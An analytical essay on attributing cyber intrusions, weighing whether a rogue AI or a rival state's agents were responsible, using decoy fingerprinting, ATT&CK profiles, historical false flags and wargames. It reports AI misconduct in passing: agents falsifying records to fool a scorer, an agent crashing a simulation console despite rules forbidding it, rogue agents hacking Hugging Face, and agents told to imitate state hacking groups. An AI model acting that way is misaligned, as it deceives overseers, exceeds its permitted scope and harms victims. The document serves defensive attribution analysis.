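Analysts may do better trying to recognise the particular AI than asking what kind of intruder it was. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that withhold something an agent needs until it does something revealing. For example, an agent may have to write a short record of a proposed change before it can get a password. Different models write such records differently, so the researchers compare the wording with samples from models they know. If the service also asks the agent to name its model, they use the answer if it is plausible and otherwise rely on the writing style.

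This method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers also picked the right harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, out of four in 92% of runs. One probe gives the agent a password and watches whether it later tries to log in with a censored version, which would show that its harness hides passwords from the model. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became useless, but the agents' writing still helped identify the model.

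These results are impressive, but the ministry would have to set up the decoy before the intruder arrived. The method also can only pick the closest match among models the researchers have already sampled. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, so an outsider would have had no sample of it. The classifier would presumably have picked the most similar model among its samples. That might have pointed to the right developer, or it might have produced a wrong match to another developer's model with a high confidence score.

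A correct match would tell the ministry what attacked it, which is at least part of the third finding it needs, but the neighbour could use the same model and harness as a rogue AI. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares the timing, network traffic and browser behaviour of AI agents that visit websites with those of people and older automated programs. In both studies, researchers gave the agents their tasks. Neither compares agents sent to break in with agents that break in without orders, which is the comparison the minister needs.

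### The features side by side

The table gives reasonable expectations, most of which nobody has measured. The last column concerns only the comparison between a rogue AI and a state's AI agents.

| Feature | State with human operators | State or gang running AI agents | Rogue AI | Help in telling a rogue AI from a state's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Mostly human pace, with scripted bursts | Very fast, perhaps with pauses for approval | Very fast, or slower if it wants to blend in | Hardly any |
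| Scale | Limited by staff, but one common flaw can give hundreds of victims | Many victims with few staff | Limited by the computing power it can use | A little; great scale suggests that someone is paying |
| Persistence | Months or years, with little activity | Thousands of attempts, or a long quiet stay if the operator wants one | Until its task or run ends, or indefinitely if it is trying to survive | A little, if activity stops for no visible reason |
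| Choice of target | Usually fits the state's interests, less so for contractors | Fits the operator's interests, plus targets the agent chose | Follows its task or its need for resources | Some, if logs show what it looked for |
| No demands | Normal for spies | Normal for spies, unusual for extortionists | Probably normal, unless it needs money | Hardly any |
| Doing far more than needed | Fairly unusual | Common | Common | A little, if it goes on for days uncorrected |
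| Capability–goal mismatch | Unusual, but possible in tests or contract work | Possible with vague instructions | Fairly likely | Considerable, but only if analysts know the goal |

### When weak clues add up

Judging the clues one at a time may understate their weight, because several weak clues can together outweigh a strong prior. Analysts can multiply the clues' likelihood ratios if, under each explanation, one clue doesn't make the next more or less likely.

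Suppose the neighbour is still 30 times as likely as a rogue AI, and the analysts think there is a one in three chance that the neighbour would use AI agents. They then learn that the intruder worked at machine speed. This is three times as probable if a rogue AI was responsible, so the odds in favour of the neighbour fall from 30:1 to 10:1. Next they learn that the intruder worked for 20 hours without a break and tried thousands of passwords. Considered alone, each of these also seems three times as probable if a rogue AI was responsible. An analyst who multiplied all three ratios would get 27 and conclude that the neighbour and a rogue AI were almost equally likely.

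She would have counted the same fact three times. Each clue shows that an AI did the work, and she already knew that from the speed. An AI used by the neighbour would probably also work through the night and try thousands of passwords, so the odds should stay at about ten to one.

A different kind of clue could shift the odds further. Suppose the intruder ignored the border files and spent its time on the ministry's old language exams, and that a rogue AI is five times as likely as the neighbour's agent to do this. The odds would fall to two to one in favour of the neighbour's agent. Another clue of equal strength would make a rogue AI the likelier explanation, but only if it were independent of the first. Searching the ministry's training department for marking schemes wouldn't be independent, because an intruder interested in the exams would be likely to do that anyway.

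Two strange actions with no obvious connection can still have a common cause. The neighbouring state might have given its agent a vague instruction, and the agent might then have done many things its operator never wanted. Analysts should therefore ask whether such a badly instructed agent would explain all the strange actions together. If it would, finding more of the same kind shouldn't change their minds much.

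The safety researcher also thought that the first rogue AIs might act irrationally, perhaps by replaying patterns from their training, and mentioned an AI that had tried to submit made-up research to an open-source project. If he is right, early cases may be easier to recognise than later ones. However, the employee who spoke to Fortune observed that the agents at Hugging Face looked fairly cautious from outside. Some of their strangest behaviour was on OpenAI's network, where Hugging Face could not see it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents there warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, in case the scorer disqualified them.

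Human-directed agents can be erratic too, as GTG-1002's operators found when Claude reported passwords that didn't work. Bizarre behaviour is therefore most useful as evidence of a rogue AI when an operator would easily have noticed it and it would have harmed the operation. If the intruder had emailed the ministry's own security team to ask for a password, for example, an intelligence service would have had every reason to stop it.

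One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees, a software engineer who builds AI products, thought it would be "futile" to look for differences between agents and people in technical traces, since both increasingly use the same devices and channels. He recommended treating agents as human attackers. That is sensible advice for stopping an intrusion, but in attribution it would lead analysts to look for a human culprit even when there isn't one.

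Behavioural clues can at least keep the ministry from blaming the neighbour by default. If its analysts see several oddities that the neighbour's involvement doesn't explain well, they should add a rogue AI to their list of suspects, even if they still consider the neighbour more likely. They could then no longer report high confidence under the American definition, which requires that they see no viable alternative.

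## Could a rogue AI leave the fingerprint of a particular state?

The ministry's analysts would have a much stronger case if the intrusion resembled the neighbour's own past work rather than state hacking in general. If they found a server or a piece of malware from one of the neighbour's earlier intrusions, they would probably rule out a rogue AI. That would be a mistake if a rogue AI could have left the same trace.

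A rogue AI could leave a particular state's fingerprint in three ways. It might use methods it learned from published threat reports, which companies and governments write to help defenders recognise particular groups. It might inherit the traces by using tools or servers that investigators associate with that state, or because a company there made the model. Or it might plant false evidence.

### How distinctive are a group's methods?

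Analysts call a group's recorded methods its TTPs, short for tactics, techniques and procedures. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists the techniques that published reports have linked to each group, so anyone can look up how a Russian or Chinese group reportedly works. The training data of many AI models probably includes these lists.

Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, checked how well such lists identify a group. Only 52 of the 152 groups in the catalogue's April 2024 edition had a technique listed for no other group. Some of those techniques probably aren't unique to one group. For example, the catalogue listed flooding a network with traffic only for APT28, a Russian military group, although it is a common form of attack.

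Software is a better guide, since 111 of the 152 groups (73%) had used a program linked to no other group in the catalogue. But in Malpedia, a catalogue of 800 groups, only 24% had such a program listed, largely because there are few reports on the lesser-known groups.

Combinations of techniques may distinguish groups better than single techniques do. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) looked for techniques that tend to occur together in a group's record, and found little overlap between the groups it studied. The combinations that groups did share mostly involved avoiding detection and exploring the victim's network, which nearly every intruder has to do. Saha and colleagues also found that most pairs of groups had few techniques in common, but warn that this may only reflect gaps in the reports.

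### Agents that were told to imitate a state

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could reproduce a particular group's methods. They gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the identities of five well-known groups in turn. For each group, the agent received several pages of instructions based on the group's ATT&CK page, including the group's aims, habits and typical methods, with example commands. The rest of the agent's set-up was the same for every group.

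The agents attacked two simulated networks. One belonged to an imaginary technology company and had about 20 computers. The other, which the researchers call the military network, belonged to a hospital and a government agency. It had about 15 computers and stronger internal barriers. An AI defender got a 30-minute head start, and each attack could then last up to about five and a half hours. There were 20 experiments, one for each combination of five groups, two networks and two defending models.

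All ten attacks on the company succeeded, and the agents took full control of between 2 and 12 computers. On the military network, the barriers stopped nearly everything, and only one agent gained control of any computers. The researchers then listed the techniques the agents had used against the company and checked how many appeared in the assigned group's official profile. The table combines each group's two company runs.

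| Group the agent imitated | Usually linked to | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russian foreign intelligence | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| Sandworm (APT44) | Russian military intelligence | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues conclude from these figures that the agents reproduced state tradecraft well enough "to be plausibly mistaken for the real groups". The experiments don't show this, because the percentages measure only how closely each agent matched the group it was imitating. Testing whether an analyst would name the wrong culprit would require comparing each run with the other four groups too, and preferably with an agent that had no assigned identity.

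The paper's lists suggest that many of the matches would have fitted several groups. At least a dozen techniques are on the lists for all five groups, including logging in with a valid account and collecting files from a computer the intruder already controls. An agent playing APT28 that used these techniques scored a match with APT28, but it would have scored the same match with Lazarus. Balassone and colleagues also treat one way of reusing stolen passwords as characteristic of the APT28 runs, but their results include it in runs where the agent played Lazarus, APT41 or Sandworm.

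The ministry could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its analysts identify 20 techniques in the intrusion and find 14 of them on the neighbour's list. That 70% match is almost no evidence against the neighbour if four other groups match on 12, 13, 14 and 15 of the techniques. But an analyst who already suspects the neighbour may never check the other groups, and so may treat the match as strong evidence.

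The agents also used only 4% to 34% of each group's techniques that would have been possible on these networks. Balassone and colleagues concede that the traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". They argue that this still undermines attribution, because a defender can't tell such agents apart. That may be right, but being unable to identify an intruder is a different problem from mistaking it for APT28.

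The agents' intrusions lacked several things that would help an analyst recognise the real groups. The agents used no custom malware, didn't encrypt communications with their own servers and didn't try to remove forensic traces. The instructions for APT29 described operations that last for months and leave very little behind, but the agent given them guessed passwords noisily enough to set off alarms, as the others did. Since a group's own software identifies it better than its techniques do, someone who knew APT29 well would probably have noticed the difference.

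The measurements have other weaknesses. The same AI model wrote the first report on each run, including the list of techniques, though a human supervisor checked it against the logs. The main experiments used only one attacking model and one set of agent software, although a preliminary test with independently written software gave matches in the same range for APT28 and APT29. The lead authors also work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software and supplies one of the defending models to governments, though the paper declares no competing interests. This is reason for caution about the paper's broad claims, but its technique lists are detailed enough for others to check.

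The experiments show that a person with few resources can make an agent use many of a group's documented methods. A state that wanted to frame a rival would still have to supply the missing malware and servers, but the agent could do much of the rest. Analysts should therefore give a match with a published profile somewhat less weight than they used to.

### What an AI does when nobody gives it an identity

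A rogue AI would not normally be told to imitate APT28, so the best guide to its behaviour is the early part of the experiments, when the assigned identities made hardly any difference. Balassone and colleagues report that all 20 agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Most agents got little further on the military network, and in nine of the ten attacks there, the researchers rated the resemblance to the assigned group as low or absent.

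Differences between the groups appeared only later, in the company's network, and even there the agents often made the same choices. In eight of the ten company runs, the agent took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to send commands, though none of the instructions mentioned this. Agents playing Russians, Chinese and North Koreans all used the software because it was there and they could find its password.

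A rogue AI is therefore unlikely to resemble one particular state by accident, at least in its methods. If the ministry stopped it on the first day, the analysts would have only scans and failed logins, and could hardly tell who was responsible. But this would do little to clear the neighbour, which was already the main suspect because of the border dispute.

A rogue AI could realistically have an assigned identity if it escaped from a security exercise. Security teams often imitate known hacking groups to test a network's defences, and MITRE publishes plans for doing so. Suppose an agent imitating the Russian group Sandworm escaped from such an exercise and attacked a real power company. It would use Sandworm's methods even though nobody had ordered the attack or meant to frame Russia.

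No agent escaped in these experiments, which ran on isolated networks. But during preliminary runs, the researchers responded to the agents' behavior by adding rules that forbade cheating and put the systems running the simulation off limits. An agent still crashed the simulation's console in one of the final runs. Investigators at the power company would see only the methods. Even if they recovered the agent's instructions, they would have to work out whether someone had written them for an exercise or a false flag.

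### Other people's tools and servers

A rogue AI needs computers to work from and ways into other networks, and it will probably take what it can find, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If it took over a server that had once belonged to the neighbour's intelligence service, the intrusion might match an earlier case.

Human spies have already caused this sort of confusion. The British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and NSA (2019), describe how Turla, a hacking group that many analysts link to Russia, used Iranian state hackers' tools and servers. Turla broke into the Iranians' systems and took lists of their victims, passwords for their servers and the code it needed to build versions of their tools. It also logged in to the Iranians' control servers and used them to put its own programs on victims' computers. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure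 in Widespread Attacks* calls this the first publicly known case of one state's hackers taking over a rival state's attack infrastructure.

According to RFE/RL, the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims. The tools and, in some cases, the servers were Iranian, but someone else was using them.

An Iranian intrusion could also have been blamed on Russia. In late 2017 and early 2018, the British agency had published two warnings about Turla's use of two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. Turla was using them, but later analysis found that they were very likely Iranian in origin, so finding them in a network did not prove that Turla was responsible.

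The agencies worked this out by comparing many victims. Some had both the Iranian tools and Snake, a program that Turla used. On others, a tool had been installed from an internet address associated with Iranian hackers, and a server associated with Turla had later connected to it. A log recovered from one victim's network also showed that Turla had checked more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian back door. The back door's owners would presumably have known where it was and had no need to search.

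A single victim would rarely have enough evidence to see this. The minister wants an answer by evening, but even the agencies, which had enough evidence, took a long time. SC Media describes the campaign as lasting 18 months.

The agencies say that Turla used the Iranian tools to gather intelligence for itself. They don't say it was trying to get Iran blamed. An AI could likewise create a false trail to a state without intending to deceive anybody. If it found the neighbour's back door in the ministry's network and could open it, it would have a good practical reason to use it. Turla needed secret keys to use some of the Iranian tools, so an AI would usually need them too, but AI agents have often looked for other people's keys.

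The AI might be mistaken for a rival state even if it never used the back door. A foreign ministry in a border dispute may already have the neighbour's spies in its network. Technicians who searched the network after a noisy AI intrusion could find the spies' malware and assume the spies were responsible. Both simulated networks in the experiments contained remains of earlier intrusions, and the defenders had half an hour to look for them before the new attack began. The ministry's analysts would have no such head start, and would have to establish whether the old malware was connected to the new activity, for example by checking which accounts each had used and when.

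Analysts can also come to associate agent software with a particular state. Those who link the Cairn operations and GTG-1002 to China might add the habits of those agents to the groups' profiles. An agent that later escaped from a test and ran on the same software or model could then closely match a Chinese group's profile. Because that profile partly describes the AI, the match would be weak evidence of Chinese involvement.

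### Does it matter who made the model?

The country where an open-weight model was developed is poor evidence of who was behind an intrusion, since anyone in the world can download the model. If the ministry found that a company in the neighbour's country had developed it, the minister might still take this as proof that the neighbour was responsible.

In the known cases from 2025 and 2026, a model's country of origin was not a reliable sign of who was using it. GTG-1002 used an American model, and the Zhuhai operator, who probably wasn't working for a state, used a Chinese one. Axios reports that Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own infrastructure to help with its investigation. An outsider who looked at those computers that week, without knowing about the investigation, would have seen a Chinese model handling attack code inside a recently hacked American company.

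The model's origin can still be slight evidence. A state's hackers may prefer a domestic model because a foreign company could detect them or cut them off. But a gang that wants to avoid the American companies' safeguards might choose the same model. A rogue AI with no operator would also need to be able to copy its own files and run them on whatever computers it had taken over. An open-weight model from any country could meet that requirement.

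The model's origin would count heavily against the neighbour only if few people outside the neighbour's government could use the model. Even then, the origin would indicate which laboratory or agency had the model, but not whether anyone there had ordered the intrusion, as the case of OpenAI's unreleased model shows.

Language is a similar clue. In the APT1 case, a Chinese keyboard setting was evidence about the person typing. But an AI model can write notes in Chinese or Russian because of its training, its instructions or the documents it has just read.

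### Evidence planted on purpose

The best-known false flag in computer security was at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. A destructive program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer took the Games' website offline around the opening ceremony and disrupted reporters' Wi-Fi. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports that people variously suspected Russia, China and North Korea.

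The program contained evidence for all three. Cisco Talos, the research group of the technology company Cisco, found that the program wiped files in an unusual way that analysts had seen in malware from Lazarus, the North Korean group. It also looked for a file whose name resembled those in another Lazarus operation. The company Intezer Labs found that 18.5% of the program's code was shared with a tool that a Chinese group used. The program stole passwords and spread through networks in some of the same ways as NotPetya.

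These clues were weaker than they looked. The code the malware shared with the Chinese group's tool came from a free program that anyone could download. Published reports had already described Lazarus's file names and method of wiping files, so Talos thought that someone could have copied them. An AI that had read the same reports could copy them too. Talos concluded that the malware alone could not show who was responsible. By 14 February, less than a week after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had suggested that such a mixture of clues might be a false flag.

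The most convincing clue was a forgery. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record to most programs they build, listing the tools and components used. Olympic Destroyer's record was identical to one from Lazarus malware. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Kaspersky found the same record in no other file in its database. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* says the company's researchers noticed the match on 13 February but did not announce a connection because it seemed too good to be true.

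They then checked the record against the rest of the program. According to the record, the program was built with Microsoft tools from the 1990s, but the code contained features that only the 2010 version produces. Someone had copied the record from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found another version of the program, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and its record was genuine. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

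Kaspersky could expose the forgery because it had a complete program in which two parts contradicted each other. An AI agent that works mostly with stolen passwords and the victim's own software may leave nothing comparable to examine. But it would also have fewer places to plant such a convincing clue.

Exposing the forgery weakened the case against North Korea, but it did not show who had carried out the attack. In October 2020, more than two and a half years later, the British government blamed Russia for a series of cyberattacks on the Games, in a statement cited in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that mistakenly blaming North Korea could have led the United States to impose sanctions or even go to war.

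If a rogue AI forged evidence against the neighbour and the ministry's analysts discovered the forgery, they would naturally ask which other state wanted to start a quarrel. They could then blame another government that was not involved.

No known published account of a 2026 intrusion shows an AI planting evidence against a state. Hugging Face did not say that any of the "decoy activity" it reported pointed to a country, and the agents falsified their own records only to fool the scorer. In the experiments, the Sandworm agent's instructions mentioned the false flags in Olympic Destroyer, but Balassone and colleagues report no planted evidence among the behaviour they describe.

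This is only moderately reassuring, because if an AI planted evidence successfully, the public record would show an intrusion by the state it had framed. But most rogue AIs would probably have little reason to try. An agent trying to pass a test gains nothing from having the victim suspect a particular government. The victim's suspicions might matter to an agent trying to survive, but an accusation against a foreign state could bring in intelligence agencies with far more resources than the victim, so it might be safer to look like a minor criminal.

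## Would officials read the anomalies as a rival's new capability?

Suppose the ministry's intruder has spent two nights going through the training department's old language exams. One of the minister's advisers says the intruder probably isn't a spy, because no spy would bother with the exams. Another says that the neighbour must have built a new AI system for hacking, and that nobody yet knows how such a system behaves. The ministry's logs are consistent with both explanations.

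During a crisis, most officials would probably attribute the anomalies to a rival's AI. In calmer times, an adviser who blamed a rogue AI would have a reasonable chance of persuading them. The evidence for both guesses is indirect. It consists of some psychology research that predates AI agents, a 1998 scare at the Pentagon and a few exercises. There is no well-documented case of officials choosing between the two explanations during a real confrontation.

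### Why an oddity might point away from the rival

When an intrusion fits the leading theory badly, analysts have a reason to look for another. Good analysts already question convenient answers, as Kaspersky's researchers did when they exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, turned this habit into a procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts first list every explanation they can think of, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. They then draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each clue, and work through it row by row, judging how well the clue fits each explanation. Heuer's example of an unhelpful clue is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps the doctor decide which illness it is. Finally, the analysts try to disprove the explanations,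 and prefer the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

At the ministry, only the language exams in the table would distinguish the neighbour's AI agents from a rogue AI, so under Heuer's procedure the exams would be the most useful clue. An analyst who was simply building a case against the neighbour might ignore them as noise.

Heuer also warned analysts not to reject an explanation just because they have found no evidence for it. He was thinking of deception, which leaves little evidence when it succeeds. The warning applies equally to a rogue AI, because a victim's logs contain little evidence of whether anyone sent the intruder.

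All this depends on someone considering a rogue AI as a possible culprit. Since July 2026, an analyst who suggests one has been able to cite a first confirmed case, Hugging Face. She can also suggest a simple check, asking the large AI companies whether they were running hacking tests that week, though OpenAI might at first have given her the wrong answer. Bollinger and colleagues probably come closest to this hopeful view in print, since their proposals for detecting escaped AI systems assume that defenders will investigate oddities rather than explain them away. Hugging Face's decision not to name a state also supports it.

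The minister may even hope that the intruder was a rogue AI. If nobody sent it, she has less reason to confront the neighbour. If she wants to avoid a confrontation, she therefore has a motive to listen to the adviser who suggests that a rogue AI was responsible.

### Why officials might blame the rival anyway

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people commonly see others' behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials see the muddle inside their own government but only the results of what another government does, so a mistake, a junior officer's initiative or two departments working at cross purposes can look like policy.

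An analyst who thought the weekend timing at Hugging Face was planned would have made this mistake. But the case doesn't fit Jervis's point perfectly, because the agents did divide up work and pass on instructions. An outsider who noticed the coordination would have been wrong only in assuming that a government was directing it.

Jervis also argued that people fit new information to what they already believe, and that this is often sensible. Most evidence in international politics is ambiguous, so an analyst who gave up a well-supported view at every discrepancy would never hold one for long. The ministry's analysts have good reasons to suspect the neighbour, and they could easily be wrong to abandon that suspicion because of some language exams.

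Officials could explain almost any anomaly as a rival's new capability. They could take a senseless choice of target as a test of the system, foolish mistakes as signs of an early version, and the rival's denials as normal secrecy about weapons. Analysts should be wary of an explanation this flexible, but it may also be true, since states do experiment with AI agents and these can behave oddly.

Schneier is the best-known writer to have suggested that something like this would happen. He remarked that the July incident would have been an international crisis had the model been Chinese. *Red Kraken*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, unintentionally illustrates this. It opens with "two harbingers of a new age of cyber strategy": the attack on Hugging Face and a speech by Xi Jinping about China's leading role in AI. It then urges American intelligence agencies to compile extensive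 lists of warning signs to track how adversaries adopt AI.

The article correctly names OpenAI's models as the intruder, and preparing for Chinese AI agents is reasonable. But these warning lists could affect how analysts interpret the next strange intrusion, because an analyst whose lists all concern rivals' AI has a place to record it as a possible sign of a Chinese or Russian programme, but not of an AI that nobody sent.

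### How the same clue can lead to different conclusions

A hypothetical example shows how much analysts' conclusions depend on what they believed beforehand. An intruder breaks into a government network and goes for a target that puzzles the analysts. They think a state or a criminal gang would choose such a target 5% of the time, and a rogue AI 50% of the time. The table gives their conclusions in calm times and in a crisis.

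| | State | Criminals | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, before the clue | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Calm, after the clue | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| Crisis, before the clue | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Crisis, after the clue | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Crisis, after the clue, if a state would choose such a target 30% of the time | 97% | 2% | 2% |

(Rounding stops some rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

To get the second row, the analysts multiply each starting probability by the chance of a baffling target under that explanation. This gives 2.5% for a state, 2.25% for criminals and 2.5% for a rogue AI. These add up to 7.25%, and 2.5 divided by 7.25 is about 34%. A rogue AI started out much less likely than a state, but the two are now equally likely.

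In a crisis, the same clue raises the analysts' probability of a rogue AI from 1% to only 9%. They have taken the clue into account and reasoned correctly, but one clue of this strength can't make a rogue AI likely when the starting probability is so low.

They may have been wrong to start from 1%. A border crisis gives the neighbour more reason to hack the ministry, but it doesn't make gangs or rogue AIs any less active. Suppose that in calm times, out of every hundred intrusions, the state carries out 50, criminals 45 and rogue AIs 5. If the other two carry on as before, the state would have to carry out 450, nine times as many, to produce the crisis figures. That increase may be realistic for a foreign ministry on the eve of a war, but it is much less plausible for a statistics office or a university. Analysts who apply the crisis figures to every strange intrusion that week would therefore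 blame the rival too readily.

The last row shows what happens if the analysts accept the story about a new capability. They decide that the rival's new AI programme might well act strangely, so they raise the chance that a state would choose a baffling target from 5% to 30%. The probability that a rogue AI was responsible is then about 2% instead of 9%. The baffling target now raises the probability that the rival state was responsible from 90% to 97%, whereas with the original estimate it lowered that probability to 83%.

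The analysts may have a good reason to raise the figure, since the Cairn cases suggest that 5% is too low for a state that uses AI agents. But 30% needs strong justification. Suppose the rival's older methods lead to a baffling target 5% of the time and its new programme does so 50% of the time, as often as a rogue AI. The average then reaches 30% only if there is about a 56% chance that the rival, assuming it was responsible, used the new programme. A spy's report about the programme might justify that belief. The baffling target can't, because the analysts would then be counting it twice, once as evidence that the programme exists and again as evidence that the rival used it.

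This change also makes later clues much weaker. In the crisis, the state starts out 90 times as likely as a rogue AI to be responsible. With the original estimates, each independent clue as strong as the baffling target divides those odds by ten, so two would make a rogue AI slightly more likely than the state. With the 30% estimate it would take nine, and investigators would probably not find that many in one intrusion.

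An explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the evidence. Few analysts would write down a zero for a rogue AI, but leaving it off the list of explanations has the same effect. The July incident probably matters most here. If analysts in a crisis used to give a rogue AI one chance in a thousand and now give it one in a hundred, the baffling target would raise that to about 9% instead of 1%. They would still mostly suspect the rival, but 9% might be enough for someone to phone the AI companies before the minister makes a speech.

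### When the Pentagon suspected Iraq

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified American military computers while the United States was building up its forces in the Persian Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, which had been obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. By 25 February they knew of at least 11 compromised Defense Department systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents. Vatis (1999), the head of the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, put the eventual total at more than 500 military, civilian government and private systems in his testimony, *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999*.

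Several things pointed to Iraq. The intrusions began as about 2,000 Marines were leaving for the Gulf. Some of the traffic came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. The intruders had also reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, which mattered more than usual during a deployment. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that these systems held the core data for managing American forces and sending them into the field.

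According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton early in the search for the culprits that the attacks might be the first shots of a genuine cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. They turned out to be the work of two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them.

Each clue had a harmless explanation. The teenagers routed their traffic through computers in several countries, one of which happened to be in the Emirates. They got in through a vulnerability that many military administrators hadn't patched, despite instructions in December to do so. The break-ins coincided with the build-up, but the Pentagon would have noticed the timing only because it was preparing for a war.

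Hamre called the intrusions "the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon has seen to date". Officials showed the tendency Jervis described when they saw a pattern across many bases and inferred that an organisation was behind it. The intruders were a few teenagers using the same weakness wherever they found it. An AI agent that tried one method on hundreds of computers could create the same impression.

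It is less clear how firmly anyone believed that Iraq was responsible. Vatis told the Senate that the timing and the providers in the Gulf "caused many to believe that Iraq was behind the intrusions". But in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), a Pentagon news story from that March, Hamre said that after about a week officials became convinced it was probably hackers, though they couldn't be sure because part of the trail led overseas. The FBI had caught the teenagers by the time he said this, so he may have remembered being more sceptical than he was.

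Records from February partly support him. The FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), an internal memo of 18 February, mentions major concern at the Defense Department about the "scale and timing" of the intrusions but doesn't name Iraq. On 26 February, Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) relayed a Washington Post report that officials were alarmed by the timing but had no evidence that the intruders were trying to disrupt the deployments. So the suspicion reached the president, but it doesn't seem to have become a firm conclusion.

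Officials in that case had two advantages that the ministry might lack. The first was a familiar alternative to blaming a rival state. Hamre said that people tried to get into the Pentagon's computers every day for fun, so it was natural for an official to think "probably hackers". A rogue AI is still a far less ordinary suspect, even after July 2026. The second was a trail that investigators could follow to its end. They sought nine court orders and kept the intruders busy with worthless files while they traced the connections to a house in Cloverdale. Investigators who trace a rogue AI may end up at a hijacked server whose owner knows nothing about it.

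Vatis concluded that investigators cannot make assumptions until they have gathered enough facts. Gathering them took about three weeks in 1998, during which no strikes on Iraq began, but the minister has only until evening.

### RAND's exercise

RAND has come closest to testing the question directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise named Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. In the first turn, the organisers didn't say who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they announced that uncontrolled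 AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

In all four runs, participants discussed who the most likely culprit was during the first turn. Their suspects already included a rogue AI, along with China and terrorists, more than a year before the Hugging Face incident.

Smith and colleagues don't report how many participants favoured each explanation, or whether anyone changed their mind during the discussion. They list "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC Involvement?" among the key issues, which suggests that the People's Republic of China (PRC) was the suspect people worried about most, although the heading is the writers' summary and not a vote. The exercise therefore shows that people in such a meeting can think of a rogue AI as an explanation, but not whether they would accept it.

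The participants also had more prompting to consider a rogue AI than real officials would get. The exercise belonged to a series about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Even in the first turn, the options for discussion included shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. RAND chose many of the players for their work on or interest in AI policy. It counted only 17 current or former government officials among the 50, and the rest were analysts. A group like this is much more likely to mention a rogue AI than a cabinet focused on troop movements.

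The response participants wanted depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, participants wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

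Participants thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan to deter China while asking Beijing for close cooperation on its computer networks. This makes a small probability easy to neglect. If the analysts in the invented crisis report a 9% chance of a rogue AI, officials can't devote 9% of their policy to it. They have to choose one response, and choosing the one that suits the more likely culprit may make it harder to get the cooperation they would need if they were wrong.

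Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of important systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These would give analysts more time. But officials couldn't put off choosing for long, because participants in every run also worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses.

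The second turn doesn't show whether officials would accept evidence of a rogue AI, because the organisers told the players that one was responsible. A real announcement would come from an agency or a company, and officials would ask how it knew.

### Deciding with a doubtful attribution

Exercises often leave out this question. An article in The Cipher Brief about designing cyber exercises calls attribution one of the easiest "distractions" from choosing a response. The Red Kraken exercise also left out attribution. CSIS held it with members of two U.S. House committees on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. The players knew from the start who was attacking, because they faced a crisis over Taiwan and an AI agent played Beijing. The article imagines leaders in such a crisis trying to decide whether Beijing is "signaling, preparing for war,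 or beginning an attack", all of which assume that Beijing is responsible.

An earlier set of CSIS wargames did include doubtful attributions. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) reports on three games in which experts from government, industry and research organisations played the American cabinet.

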